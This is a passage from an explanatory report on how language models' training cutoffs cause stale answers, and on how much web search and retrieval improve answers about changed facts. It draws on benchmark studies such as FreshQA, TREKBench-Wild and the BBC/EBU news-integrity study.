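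For xAI's Grok-4, the two breaks came on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, close to the stated cutoff of November 2024. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the only break came in September 2023, although the stated cutoff was mid-2024 and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 had two breaks, with an average score of 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 was accurate as an end date, but the model's knowledge of the previous two years was patchy. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier break marks the end of one phase of training.

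A model trained to decline questions about events after a certain date would show a break even if it had been trained on newer text, so the team counts refusals separately. Grok-4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77.0% across its breaks, so its measured cutoff could partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of newer training data.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *FinCutBench*. They asked 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month and fitted a curve to the results that starts high, falls in a straight line and ends low. The measured boundary is the first month at the low level. They repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions, and the last column shows the range of the middle 90% of the boundaries.

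| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 – April 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March – June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March – June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March – July 2026 |

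For Haiku 4.5, the February date is the one Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge. Its training data runs to July 2025, but those last months had little visible effect on its scores. GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception, with a boundary four months after its stated cutoff, although the low end of its range is close to what we would expect from the stated date. Some facts may also have circulated before the month that Li and colleagues assigned to them, which would make a model look more up to date than it is.

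The measured cutoff date also depends on the kind of fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on monthly share prices, interest rates and other economic figures. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with a stated cutoff of December 2023, did no better than guessing on figures from after mid-2021. On the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, however, Llama's breaks came in February and September 2023. A plausible reason is that big news stories appear on thousands of pages, while the yen's average rate in a given month appears on few. If so, a model has no single true cutoff, and the PayPal question would need its own test.

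### Old answers to changes the model has read about

A model without retrieval sometimes gives an answer that was already out of date at its training cutoff. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It answered Thomas Tuchel, who had left in December 2020 and whom the club had since replaced with other coaches. The right answer, Luis Enrique, was appointed after the cutoff. For the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, who was still in office at the cutoff.

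*Set the Clock* (2024) reports the same tendency on a larger scale. Models such as Llama 2, with training data up to 2022, mostly gave answers from earlier years such as 2019.

A model may give an outdated answer because its weights lack the newer fact, or because they contain both facts and it favors the older one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. From the public database Wikidata, they collected 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person succeeded another in a post such as head of state, chief executive or head coach. They compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the two names, averaged per token so that long names weren't at a disadvantage. The older name scored higher in 53–54% of cases.

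That is close to chance, and in many of the cases the model hadn't learned the newer name. So the team kept only the cases where the newer name became reasonably probable once the question included a date, as in "As of 2023, who was …". Models favoured the older name on the plain question and the newer name on the dated one in 4% to 10% of these cases, depending on the model. For heads of state, the share was 7% to 24%. With a short date prefix, models gave the newer name in 61–81% of these conflicts, but this overstates the prefix's effect, because the team had selected only cases where a dated question already favoured the newer name.

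So a date in the prompt can help if the change is in the model's training data, but it can't supply information about a change after the training cutoff. The four models have at most 8 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

The evidence from medicine is weaker than it first appears. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) identified 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict, mostly before the tested models' training cutoffs. For example, Cochrane's 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, while its 2019 review found that they may. Eight models gave the outdated verdict in 32–41% of their answers, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information) would give it a third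 of the time.

The more useful evidence from Vladika and colleagues comes from searching the public training text of one of the models, OLMo 2, for the title of each review. Older reviews appeared more often, and the counts fell almost steadily by year. Together with the link between repetition and recall in nanochat, this suggests that models give the old value because it has had years to spread across the web, while the new one has had only the time between the change and the cutoff. Neither team tested that explanation directly on changed facts.

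### Why a closed-book answer is sometimes current

A closed-book model can answer correctly about the present without knowing about it, most often because nothing has changed. Qian and colleagues found that repeating the previous month's figure picked the correct option for 47% of their numerical facts, and that "no change" was the right answer about the Federal Reserve's interest rate in 78% of months. They therefore left out the numerical facts that could be answered this way, and weighted the rate decisions so that always choosing "unchanged" scored only a third.

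Sometimes a fact changes and then changes back. Vu and colleagues give the example of the most recent Emmy award for best drama series. *Succession* won in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote, so a model trained in 2021 could get the question right with a stale answer.

Other questions can be answered correctly by guessing. Pęzik and colleagues point to a question about who won a US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, which a model that picks one of the two names at random will get right half the time. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time.

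Early announcements are harder to spot. Companies usually name a new chief executive weeks before the handover. If PayPal announced Enrique Lores's appointment before a model's cutoff, the model could correctly name him in August, even though he took over after the cutoff.

### What the user sees

Without a source to check, a user can judge an answer only by how it reads, and a stale answer reads like a correct one. "Alex Chriss" is a real name, attached to the right company, and the user may remember it too. Software that measures the model's confidence does no better. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether several such methods could distinguish facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that hadn't. The methods scored 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

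Invented answers also look plausible. Asked to name the coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama 2 gave Bilić, the surname of a former Croatia manager, instead of Jelavić. Elbadry and colleagues count an answer as invented when it matches nobody in the club's recorded history, so gaps in the records will cause a few real former coaches to be counted as invented. Asking again may expose an invented name, but getting the same name again doesn't prove it is right.

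A refusal is the only one of these errors that is obvious to the user, who loses an answer but gains no false belief. But a refusal doesn't reliably show what the model has stored. Qian and colleagues let GPT-5 choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value" plus a best guess. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27% for guessing. Most of those facts came from before its cutoff, so a user who gets a refusal can't infer that the fact is new.

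When a user's question contains a false premise, the model can build its answer on that mistake. On FreshQA, T5 and Google's PaLM corrected at most 1.6% of such questions, and ChatGPT, the best model under strict scoring, corrected 42.7%. When the prompt included search results, telling GPT-3.5 to check the premise first raised its score on false-premise questions by 23.4 points but lowered its overall score by 20.8 points, because it did much worse on questions with valid premises.

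When a fact changes, a question that used to be reasonable can rest on a false premise. "How much longer will Brittney Griner spend in the Russian prison?" made sense until Russia released the American basketball player in December 2022. "How long has Alex Chriss been running PayPal?" made sense until March 2026. A model trained before then has no information that the premise is now false, and if the prompt includes today's date, it can calculate his tenure to the month. The user then gets a precise figure that seems to confirm that he still runs the company.

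## How much does retrieval improve answers about changed facts?

Retrieval usually improves answers about changed facts, but the measured effect ranges from a gain of 49 percentage points to a loss of more than 12. The effect depends on the questions, the model and the search tool.

The first comparison used questions with a fixed answer key. On Natural Questions, the largest closed-book T5 model got 34.5% right, or 36.6% with extra training on names and dates, while RAG got 44.5%. (Lewis and colleagues list these T5 scores, which are about two points higher than the ones Roberts and colleagues report.) RAG's advantage was much smaller on WebQuestions, another fixed set, where its best score was 45.5% and T5's was 44.7%.

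A benchmark with fixed answers can show that retrieval is more accurate than closed-book recall, but not whether a system stays accurate when the answers change.

### Replacing the index

Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They used a template to turn each post into a question, such as "Who is the President of Peru?" They put the questions to the same trained system twice, first with an index built from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then with one built from a December 2018 copy, and checked the answers against the leaders of both years.

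| Index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

At least 64% of the answers changed between the two runs. The model's weights were the same in both, so the index alone accounts for the difference.

The template doesn't include a year, so each row describes one set of answers. With the 2018 index, the system gave the current leader 68% of the time, a stale answer 12% of the time, and some other wrong answer 20% of the time. It gave stale answers even though every article in the index dated from December 2018 or before and the posts were among the best documented in the world. Lewis and colleagues didn't trace whether the old names came from the articles or from BART's weights.

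With only 82 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points, which makes 70% and 68% indistinguishable but hardly matters for a gap of more than 50 points. The design of the test is a bigger limitation. Every question had the same simple form, and Wikipedia's editors had already updated most of the relevant pages by the time of the 2018 copy, whereas the web is messier. Lewis and colleagues also didn't put the 82 questions to a closed-book model, so the test shows that an index can be updated but doesn't measure how much retrieval adds.

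### Putting search results in the prompt

Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, replaced the Wikipedia index with Google Search. They generated answers with Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights whose training text ended in November 2020, and didn't train it further.

Their system sends the question to Google unchanged, collects the text of the top 20 pages and cuts it into six-sentence paragraphs. It ranks the paragraphs by how closely their wording matches the question, giving more weight to rarer words. Each of the top 50 paragraphs goes into its own prompt, after 15 worked examples, each with evidence, a question and an answer. Gopher writes four answers per paragraph, and the system picks one of the 200.

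On SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, search raised overall accuracy from 26.3% to 28.1%. On the 80 questions about 2021 or later, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 22.4%.

The team emphasised that accuracy on the newer questions was still well below the overall figure, and suggested that Gopher's old knowledge conflicted with the new evidence. That may be true, but the newer questions also started from a much lower score, and search improved them more, by 6.6 points compared with 1.8. On 80 questions, 6.6 points is about five extra correct answers, so the evidence for either interpretation is weak.

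On Natural Questions, the search engine usually found the answer, and most of the loss in accuracy came in reading the paragraphs and choosing among the candidates. The correct answer appeared somewhere in the 50 retrieved paragraphs for 85.0% of the questions, but the system was right only 32.7% of the time when it picked the answer to which Gopher gave the highest probability. Gopher alone got 25.8%, and it got 61.7% when given the passage that human annotators had marked as containing the answer.

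The best method of choosing an answer raised accuracy to 38.4%. It also scored how probable the question would be given the paragraph and the proposed answer, which lowers the score of a name that appears in the text but has little to do with the question. The weighted sum from the original RAG paper did worst of the three combined scoring methods, probably because word overlap was a poor way to weight the paragraphs.

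Search also made up for size. A 7-billion-weight model with five paragraphs from Google did better on Natural Questions than Gopher did without them.

### FreshPrompt

Vu and colleagues tested a simpler method, FreshPrompt, on FreshQA, their test of questions whose answers change at different speeds. It uses one search and one prompt. The system sends the question to Google as written and collects the ordinary results along with extras such as the answer box and the related questions that Google displays. It puts every item into the same format:

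- the web page it came from
- its date
- its title
- a snippet of text
- the words that the search engine highlighted

The system sorts the items from oldest to newest and keeps the most recent ones, ten in the standard version for GPT-4. The question comes last, right after the newest evidence. For the PayPal question, an old interview with Chriss would come near the top and the announcement of Lores's appointment near the bottom. Five worked examples at the start of the prompt show the model how to reason about evidence from different dates before answering.

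Under strict scoring, which checks every claim, retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy from 28.6% to 75.6%. The best version, with 15 items of evidence, reached 77.6%, a gain of 49.0 points. Under relaxed scoring, which checks only the main answer, the best version raised accuracy from 46.4% to 79.0%, a gain of 32.6 points.

Without search, GPT-4 often began its answers with a warning about its training cutoff, which strict scoring penalises. Search made the warning unnecessary, which partly explains why the gain is larger under strict scoring. The gain under relaxed scoring is therefore the better estimate of how many more answers were right.

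The table gives strict scores by question type. The last column gives the scores for Google Search without a language model, where the answer is Google's answer box or, if there isn't one, the top result's snippet.

| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | Google's top result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3% | 94.4% | 68.3% |
| Slow-changing | 4.0% | 77.6% | 46.4% |
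| Fast-changing | 12.0% | 59.2% | 32.0% |
| False-premise | 33.9% | 71.0% | 11.3% |

Google's top result beat GPT-4 alone on every type of question except those with false premises. GPT-4 did far better than either when given the search results. Questions about fast-changing facts remained the hardest, with about four in ten answers still wrong.

The amount of evidence mattered more than its order. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one item of evidence, 70.6% with five, and 75.6% with ten. When Vu and colleagues gave it only the snippets, it scored 74.8% with them sorted by date and 72.4% with them shuffled at random, a difference of 12 questions out of 500.

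How the system uses the search engine also matters. Self-Ask, an earlier method, has the model split a question into smaller ones and answers those through Google. With GPT-4 it scored 47.8%, nearly 28 points below FreshPrompt, which also used GPT-4 and Google.

### The same models with and without search in 2026

GPT-4 is now several generations old. The most useful recent comparison is in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). They built a test, TREKBench-Wild, from 144 questions in three existing sets and ran each model on it once closed-book and once with web search.

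The questions are much harder than asking who runs PayPal. The 49 from FreshQA have answers that change quickly and require more than one step of reasoning. Another 31 come from InfoDeepSeek, a set written for models that search repeatedly. The last 64 come from SealQA, whose writers kept revising each question until leading models consistently failed it.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Closed-book | With search | Gain (points) |
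|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 August 2025 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not stated | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | 13.9% | 34.7% | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | 15.3% | 17.4% | 2.1 |

All these models ran at high reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model work through more text before it answers. They are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so their scores are better evidence of how the gain varies than of what the best systems can do today.

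Many of the questions aren't about post-cutoff facts, which may explain why the closed-book scores look high for a test of changing facts. Of the 144 questions, 26 concern 2024 or earlier, 91 concern 2025 and only 21 concern 2026 (the other six give no year). GPT-5.4's training data could include most of 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated cutoff is seven months earlier than GPT-5.4's, which may be one reason it gained more from search. The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 has nearly the same cutoff as GPT-5.4 but scored about half as high without search.

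Some of the answer key was also out of date. Hu and colleagues checked the errors and found that some answers had been marked wrong because of mistakes in the key. In 76% of those cases, the true answer had changed since the key was written. They did not correct the scores for these mistakes. A model that finds the latest answer can therefore lose a point, while a closed-book model that remembers the old one can gain it, so the table probably understates the benefit of search somewhat.

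### Why the gain depends on the model and the search tool

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B are similar in size and scored within two points of each other without search. With search, Qwen answered 34 more of the 144 questions correctly, and Gemma answered three more. Both used the same search service, Tavily, so the difference must come from the queries they wrote, the pages they opened, or how they used what they found.

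How much a model reads may affect how much it gains from search. In tests by Walters and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b almost never answered from search snippets alone, while the small model qwen3-8b usually did. On TREKBench-Wild, search raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 20.8 points and qwen3-8b's by only 4.2. These results fit the idea that models gain more when they open pages, but they can't establish it because they cover only two models and come from two different tests, and qwen3-8b is weaker in other ways too.

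The search tool matters as well, and its effect is different for different models. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B with four tools:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Anthropic's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

All four search tools improved Qwen's answers, but three of them made GPT-5.4's answers worse than they were without search. With Tavily, GPT-5.4's large lead over a much smaller model almost disappeared.

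Nearly all of GPT-5.4's losses with Tavily were on InfoDeepSeek, where its correct answers fell from 17 of 31 to 6. It got 33 FreshQA questions right instead of 34, and 20 SealQA questions instead of 19. A small set of multi-step questions can therefore turn an overall gain into a loss, and 11 lost answers are weak evidence that search generally hurts a strong model.

GPT-5.4's own tool worked far better for it, perhaps because OpenAI trained the model to use that particular tool. The gap may also reflect that Qwen couldn't call OpenAI's tool directly. It sent each request to a GPT model, which ran the search and returned only a list of results. Gemini 3.1 Pro also searched through an OpenAI model in the main comparison, because Google's tool doesn't show the results it returns and Hu and colleagues needed them to analyse the errors. Gemini did slightly worse on average with Google's own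 search.

So "GPT-5.4 with search" doesn't have a single accuracy. A company that connects the model to its own search service could get an accuracy much closer to 41% than to 70% on questions like these. Most of the remaining errors happen after the search has found the right page, as discussed in a later section.

### When there is little to gain

Retrieval does two things to a set of answers. It corrects some that the model would have got wrong, and it spoils some that the model would have got right. If *c* is the model's closed-book accuracy, *f* is the share of its wrong answers that retrieval fixes and *b* is the share of its right answers that retrieval breaks, then:

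change in accuracy = (1 − c) × f − c × b

Suppose retrieval fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones. On changed facts, where the model might be right only 10% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26 points. On stable facts that the model gets right 80% of the time, the change is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02, a loss of two points. The retriever and the generator are equally good in both cases, but on stable facts the model starts with more right answers that retrieval can break.

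This helps explain an apparently poor result for RAG in *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The test uses 1,730 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, each requiring some reasoning about time. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, answered them with and without retrieved documents. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much of a reference answer it covered.

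| Documents given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 73.8 |
| BGE | 74.8 |
| DiVeR (the best retriever in the test) | 75.6 |
| The documents that annotators had chosen | 80.5 |

All three retrievers lowered the score. Even ideal documents raised it by only 3.2 points, so there wasn't much room for improvement.

The choice of questions explains a lot of this. About two-thirds concern periods before 1950, and nearly half come from the history site. Llama-3 could have learned the relevant facts in training, and perhaps the public Stack Exchange answers too. Very few of the questions concern changed facts. TEMPO therefore gives evidence about how much poor retrieval hurts answers on subjects a model has already learned, but little evidence about post-cutoff facts.

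The retrieval was also poor. DiVeR's top ten documents covered 71.4% of the time periods that the questions required, so a question comparing two periods often came with evidence about only one. Abdallah and colleagues suspect that this incomplete evidence misled the generator, which would make it worse than no evidence. They also say the generator may have struggled to combine the documents, or the marking may have missed good answers. They didn't test these explanations against each other.

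Always retrieving can therefore reduce accuracy on stable facts when a system receives questions about both stable and changed facts. Whether a model can tell which questions need a search is a separate problem.

### What assistants get wrong about the news

Benchmarks use chosen questions and controlled settings. The largest study of ordinary assistants answering questions about current affairs is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

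Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists rated 2,709 responses to these questions for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and added slant.

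The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. The rate of accuracy problems was similar across the four assistants, ranging from 18% to 22%.

The report calls outdated information "one of the most common issues", but the journalists rated accuracy as a whole, so the 20% also includes invented details, altered quotations and every other kind of error. The ratings don't show what share came from outdated facts, and some problems with old sources would have counted under sourcing instead.

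Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the current pope. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. When the broadcaster DW asked, ChatGPT still named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO and Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor. Friedrich Merz had replaced Scholz a month earlier, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which found accuracy problems in 29% of the responses that DW's journalists checked.

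Some of these answers relied on outdated sources. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, describes a Copilot answer that put NATO's membership at 30 and left out Sweden. Copilot had accurately reported a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, published before Sweden joined. Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC page from 2006. But the Toolkit notes that the source cited in ChatGPT's answer about the pope had the correct information.

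Answers about fast-moving stories had the most problems. 47% of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll rises for days or weeks after an earthquake, so articles that were accurate when published give different numbers. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

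The study doesn't measure what retrieval adds, since nobody asked the same questions with search turned off. It is also an imperfect measure of ordinary use, because the prompts included instructions to favour the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which may have steered the assistants away from better pages elsewhere. The raters worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were asked to use and, at least in the published examples, knew which assistant had written each answer.

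Accuracy may be improving. The BBC ran a similar study on answers from December 2024, and the share of BBC-rated responses with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in that round to 25% in the next. But the samples were small (362 and 237 responses), and the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity while the second used free ones. The products have also changed a good deal since mid-2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

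Across all 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17, or 0.5%. The rate was 3% in the BBC's first round.

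## Does a model know when to search and when to say it found nothing?

The original RAG system retrieved passages for every question. A search-augmented model usually chooses whether to search, which saves time and money when its weights already hold the answer. This choice allows two errors that a closed-book model can't make. The model can skip a search it needed, or it can search, find too little and answer anyway.

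According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, including facts about people and organisations that "might have changed". Claude answers questions about established facts without searching, it says. OpenAI tells developers that a model will typically search if the prompt asks for information from after its training cutoff. Developers can make either company's models search more or less readily.

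A model can't easily tell when a fact might have changed. The wording of the PayPal question gives no sign of a change, so the model should decide whether to search based on the kind of fact involved, however confident it is in its own answer.

### Recognising a question about the news

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this choice with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half concern facts from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which was, as far as the researchers knew, after the models' cutoffs. One of these questions asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half are general questions, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question has a fifth option, "not enough information".

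Five commercial models answered the questions twice, once with their developer's own search tool available and once without it.

| Model | Searched on news questions | Searched on general questions | Declined news questions when it had no search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | 43% |
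| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not measured | not measured | 59% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on 2 of the 200 general questions, so they separated the general questions from the news questions well. Mistral Small did not search on 152 of the 191 news questions that produced a usable result. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of those 152, although its search tool could have found the information, and got 42 of the rest right and 20 wrong. It searched on the other 39 news questions and got 38 right.

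The prompts may have contributed. They included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts the model didn't know, but a bug in the test program kept GPT-5 mini from receiving it. Grok received it and still searched on 90% of the news questions, so the instruction alone can't explain Mistral's result. It may affect some models more than others, though.

Models also searched more often when a question contained a time cue, such as "2025", "November" or "recent". About 58% of the news questions had one, but only one general question did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a cue and 82% of those without. Grok's rate fell from 99% to 77%, and Mistral's from 34% to 2%. Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising post-cutoff facts is therefore sensitivity to words like "recent". The PayPal question has no time cue and looks like general knowledge,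 whereas even the news questions without a cue ask about a particular event. A model might well search less often for the PayPal question than these figures suggest.

The test has other limits. The researchers inferred searches from the structure of each company's output and didn't check the method against the raw responses. Their program recorded a search every time for Gemini, so Gemini's search rates are missing. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer after 64% of its apparent searches, perhaps because the test program cut off its output. Some of the news questions were also guessable. For example, few metals are priced in rupees per 10 grams, so a question that gives such a price narrows the possible answers. When models without search chose to answer, they were right 69–79% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

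### Questions whose answers have changed

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) came closer to the PayPal case. Kale rewrote questions such as "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021?" as "Who is the current CEO of Company X?" and kept 288 whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs. In August 2026, four models answered them using their own search tools. The models could search at most twice, and the prompt didn't encourage them to search.

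For comparison, Kale also built a simple pipeline that searched Google for every question. The same model summarised the titles and snippets of the top two results, then answered from that summary.

| Model | Searched | Correct, own search | Correct, when it searched | Correct, Google pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | about 78% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | about 67% | 85.3% |
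| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | about 78% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | about 71% | 88.1% |

The models skipped the search on 18 to 36 of the 288 questions and got all of those wrong, so their accuracy when they did search (fourth column) is the third column divided by the second. If they had always searched, with the same success, they would have gained 4 to 10 percentage points. The Google pipeline beat them by 19 to 25 points, so missed searches explain at most about half of that gap.

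Two search results were enough for the pipeline to answer most of these questions, so the models' own searches failed on many questions that weren't especially hard. The pipeline's lead doesn't prove that Google's results are better, because the search engine, the queries and the steps all differed between the two arrangements.

To find out why, two annotators sorted a sample of up to 75 wrong answers per model, all from cases where the model had searched. (Kale's percentages for GPT-5 add up to 107%, so the ranges here leave it out.)

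- Badly worded queries caused 39–45% of the errors. In a related set of questions, one asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO" and gave the present chief executive, because it had dropped the year.
- Poor sources caused 40–48%. The query was good, but the results were outdated, unreliable or incomplete.
- In the remaining 11–16%, the model had found the right information and still gave a wrong answer.

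On the harder, multi-step questions of TREKBench-Wild, most errors came after the search had found the right page. Kale's questions needed only one fact, so there was probably less to go wrong after the search.

A second search didn't help much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 76% of the questions where it searched once and 27% of those where it searched twice. The lower accuracy doesn't mean the second search did harm, since a model is more likely to search again when the first results are poor.

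### How sure should a model be before it skips a search?

Kale also used 783 questions about facts from before the cutoffs, such as who held a post in a given year. Search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on them from 52.3% to 84.6%. The model searched on 607 of the questions. Without search, it had answered 363 of those 607 incorrectly, and searching corrected 246 (68%). It had answered the other 244 correctly, but got 26 of them (11%) wrong after searching.

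These are the two quantities in the earlier formula for the effect of retrieval, (1 − c) × f − c × b. Setting the formula to zero gives the accuracy at which search stops being worthwhile:

c = f ÷ (f + b) = 0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 0.11) ≈ 0.86

GPT-5 mini should skip the search only on questions it would get right more than about 86% of the time. It seems to have done roughly that, since it was right on 94% of the questions where it didn't search. The threshold is approximate because Kale's counts don't quite match the overall accuracies. For the two larger models, they don't match at all.

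This reasoning works for stable facts, where a model's confidence reflects how well it learned the answer, but not for facts that have changed. A model may have learned "Alex Chriss" very well, but that answer is wrong as of August 2026. Elbadry and colleagues found that measures of confidence separated changed facts from unchanged ones no better than chance, so a rule such as "search when unsure" would miss many changed facts.

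Models' stated confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy after a search. Kale asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1 and calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to 100 answers and gets 80 right, the gap for that group is 0.1. With search available, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5 mini and also rose for the other three models.

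Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident, but overconfidence can't account for all of the rise. GPT-5 mini got 84.6% of these questions right with search, so even if it had claimed complete certainty every time, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have been only about 0.15. It must also have been too cautious on some answers, and users can't rely on its stated confidence either way.

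### What counts as enough evidence

A search can return pages about the right subject that don't answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define retrieved text as sufficient if some answer to the question would be plausible given the information in that text.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with a question about which laboratory housed the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that explains what a 404 error is and lists its usual causes is just as relevant but insufficient.

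Contradictory text is insufficient unless it also helps the reader choose between the answers. For the PayPal question, the announcement of Enrique Lores's appointment is sufficient, but a company profile that names no chief executive is not. An old article that names Chriss is also sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be true. Joren and colleagues defined sufficiency this way so that a system could apply the test while answering, without being given the correct answer.

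A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, applied the definition to 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had already labelled, and it agreed with their labels on 93%. Five models then answered the questions. This table gives rounded percentages for the roughly 52 questions whose text was insufficient.

| Model | Wrong | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19% | 73% | 8% |
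| Gemma 2 27B | 35% | 56% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 54% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 50% | 10% |

All five declined at least half the time but still gave many wrong answers. On larger question sets, insufficient text seemed to do more harm. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions for which retrieval had failed. Those may be harder, so the documents didn't necessarily cause the whole increase.

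Declining less often is sometimes an improvement. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question when it had no documents and 18.6% when it had them. The documents were sufficient for about 77% of the questions, so it should have answered most of them. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

A system that declined whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. On the standard question sets, the best models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Sometimes parametric memory supplied the missing fact, and sometimes the text clarified an ambiguous question without answering it. A few of the questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right.

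### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no answer, so no document would be sufficient. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state) or assume something false. The right response is to decline, ask for clarification or point out the problem.

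Averaged over nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of appropriate responses fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

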